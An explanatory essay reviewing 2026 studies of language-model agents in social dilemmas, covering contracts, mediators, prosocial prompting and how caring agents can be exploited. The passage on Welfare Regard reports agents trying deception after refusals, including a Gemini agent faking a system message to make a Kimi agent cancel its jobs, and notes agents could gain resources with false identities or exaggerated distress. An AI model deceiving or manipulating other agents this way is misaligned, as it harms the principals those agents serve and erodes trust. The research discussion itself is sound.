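Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, make the case for rules. An instruction to be considerate works only if users and companies choose to give it, and those who do may lose out to competitors who don't. They told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. The models averaged 7 on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 100 is what they get if all cooperate. Binding contracts raised the average to 80, and a mediator that acted for players who delegated to it raised it to 70.

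Without contracts, mediators or repeated play, GPT-4o cooperated most and earned least. When the researchers simulated users switching to models that earned more, GPT-4o disappeared from the population. With any of these rules in place, the same switching raised cooperation to between 90% and 100%. The researchers note that contracts rely on transfers, which often don't work, for example when someone is emotionally attached to an item.

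Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, reply that a contract can depend only on what somebody can observe and verify. It must therefore treat situations that look alike in the same way, even if they call for different actions. They prove that selfish agents then lose some of the possible total under every available rule. The proof assumes that, under each rule, no equilibrium gives the best total in some situations. The loss follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the argument depends on how often it holds. Private tastes do not necessarily satisfy it, because the pivotal payment can give people good reason to reveal what nobody else can observe.

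In the main experiment, five models played a Prisoner's Dilemma with an added choice between high and low effort, which contracts could not cover. Some prompts told the models to maximise their own payoff, others told them to maximise the group's total, and the rest gave neither instruction. The table shows average efficiency, with 100 as the best possible total.

| | Selfish | No instruction | Prosocial |
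|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 9 | 99.5 |
| Contract without enforcement | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Enforced contract | 39 | 87 | 99.9 |

Under enforced contracts, selfish models cooperated 82% of the time but often made little effort. When the game had no effort choice, the gap between selfish and prosocial models under an enforced contract was 16 points, which could have been chance. This supports the claim that contracts fail to secure behavior they can't enforce, such as effort.

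The near-perfect prosocial scores are less impressive than they look because the models were told to maximise the total in a game where, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the best total was also fair and good for everyone. Models told neither to maximise the total nor to be selfish reached 89 with a contract that nobody enforced, so the instruction to be selfish caused much of the failure.

Instructions to help the group don't always make models cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), eight models were told to maximise the group's revenue. They had to share information to do this, but lost nothing by sharing it. Some reached about 80% of the best possible performance, but others stayed below 20% because they withheld information.

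Considerate agents can also be exploited, just as stubborn partners exploited flexible programs. Huang and colleagues concede that a single defector can make cooperation collapse and come out ahead. In a fishing simulation in *Social Priors* (2026), one model trained to be antisocial joined four ordinary ones. It caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, while the others caught 10 each, and it kept taking more as the stock ran down.

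When tastes are private, people can also exploit a caring agent by misreporting what they like. Huang and colleagues model a caring agent as one that maximises its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. If the romance is worth 4 to Ben, an assistant that represents Ann in this way values the romance at 6 + 10λ and the comedy at 5 + 13λ, so it prefers the comedy if λ is above 1/3. If the romance is really worth 7.5 to Ben, it has the higher total, 13.5 to 13, and Ann's assistant would prefer it if he reported honestly. But the comedy is worth 8 to Ben, and he can still get it by reporting 4 for the romance. A selfish assistant would ignore his report, so he would not have this reason to lie to it.

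Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found behaviour that agents could exploit by exaggerating their distress, although they did not test whether agents do this. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose between its own task and helping another agent, it kept working if the other agent's message expressed no distress or moderate distress, but nearly always helped if the distress was high. In another test, it gave resources to GPT-5.5 51% of the time when the researchers labelled that model as Claude Opus 4.8, but to a real Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5 only 15% of the time. An agent could therefore also gain resources by giving a false name. Some agents did try deception after a refusal. One Gemini agent faked a system message to get a Kimi agent to cancel its jobs, though the targeted agents generally recognised such tricks.

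Even honest agents that care about each other may fail to coordinate. Huang and colleagues mention earlier work on congestion games, such as drivers choosing routes, in which altruism can make the result worse. They set this work aside because such games are not social dilemmas, since no move is always the cooperative one and the best choice depends on what others do. The same is true of the film choice, which altruism alone does not settle.

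Huang and colleagues suggest protecting considerate agents by letting agents read each other's code and check for prosocial goals before they cooperate. This could expose a selfish assistant, but it would not reveal a false rating. Ann's assistant could confirm that Ben's assistant was built to care about her and still not know how much Ben wants to see the comedy.
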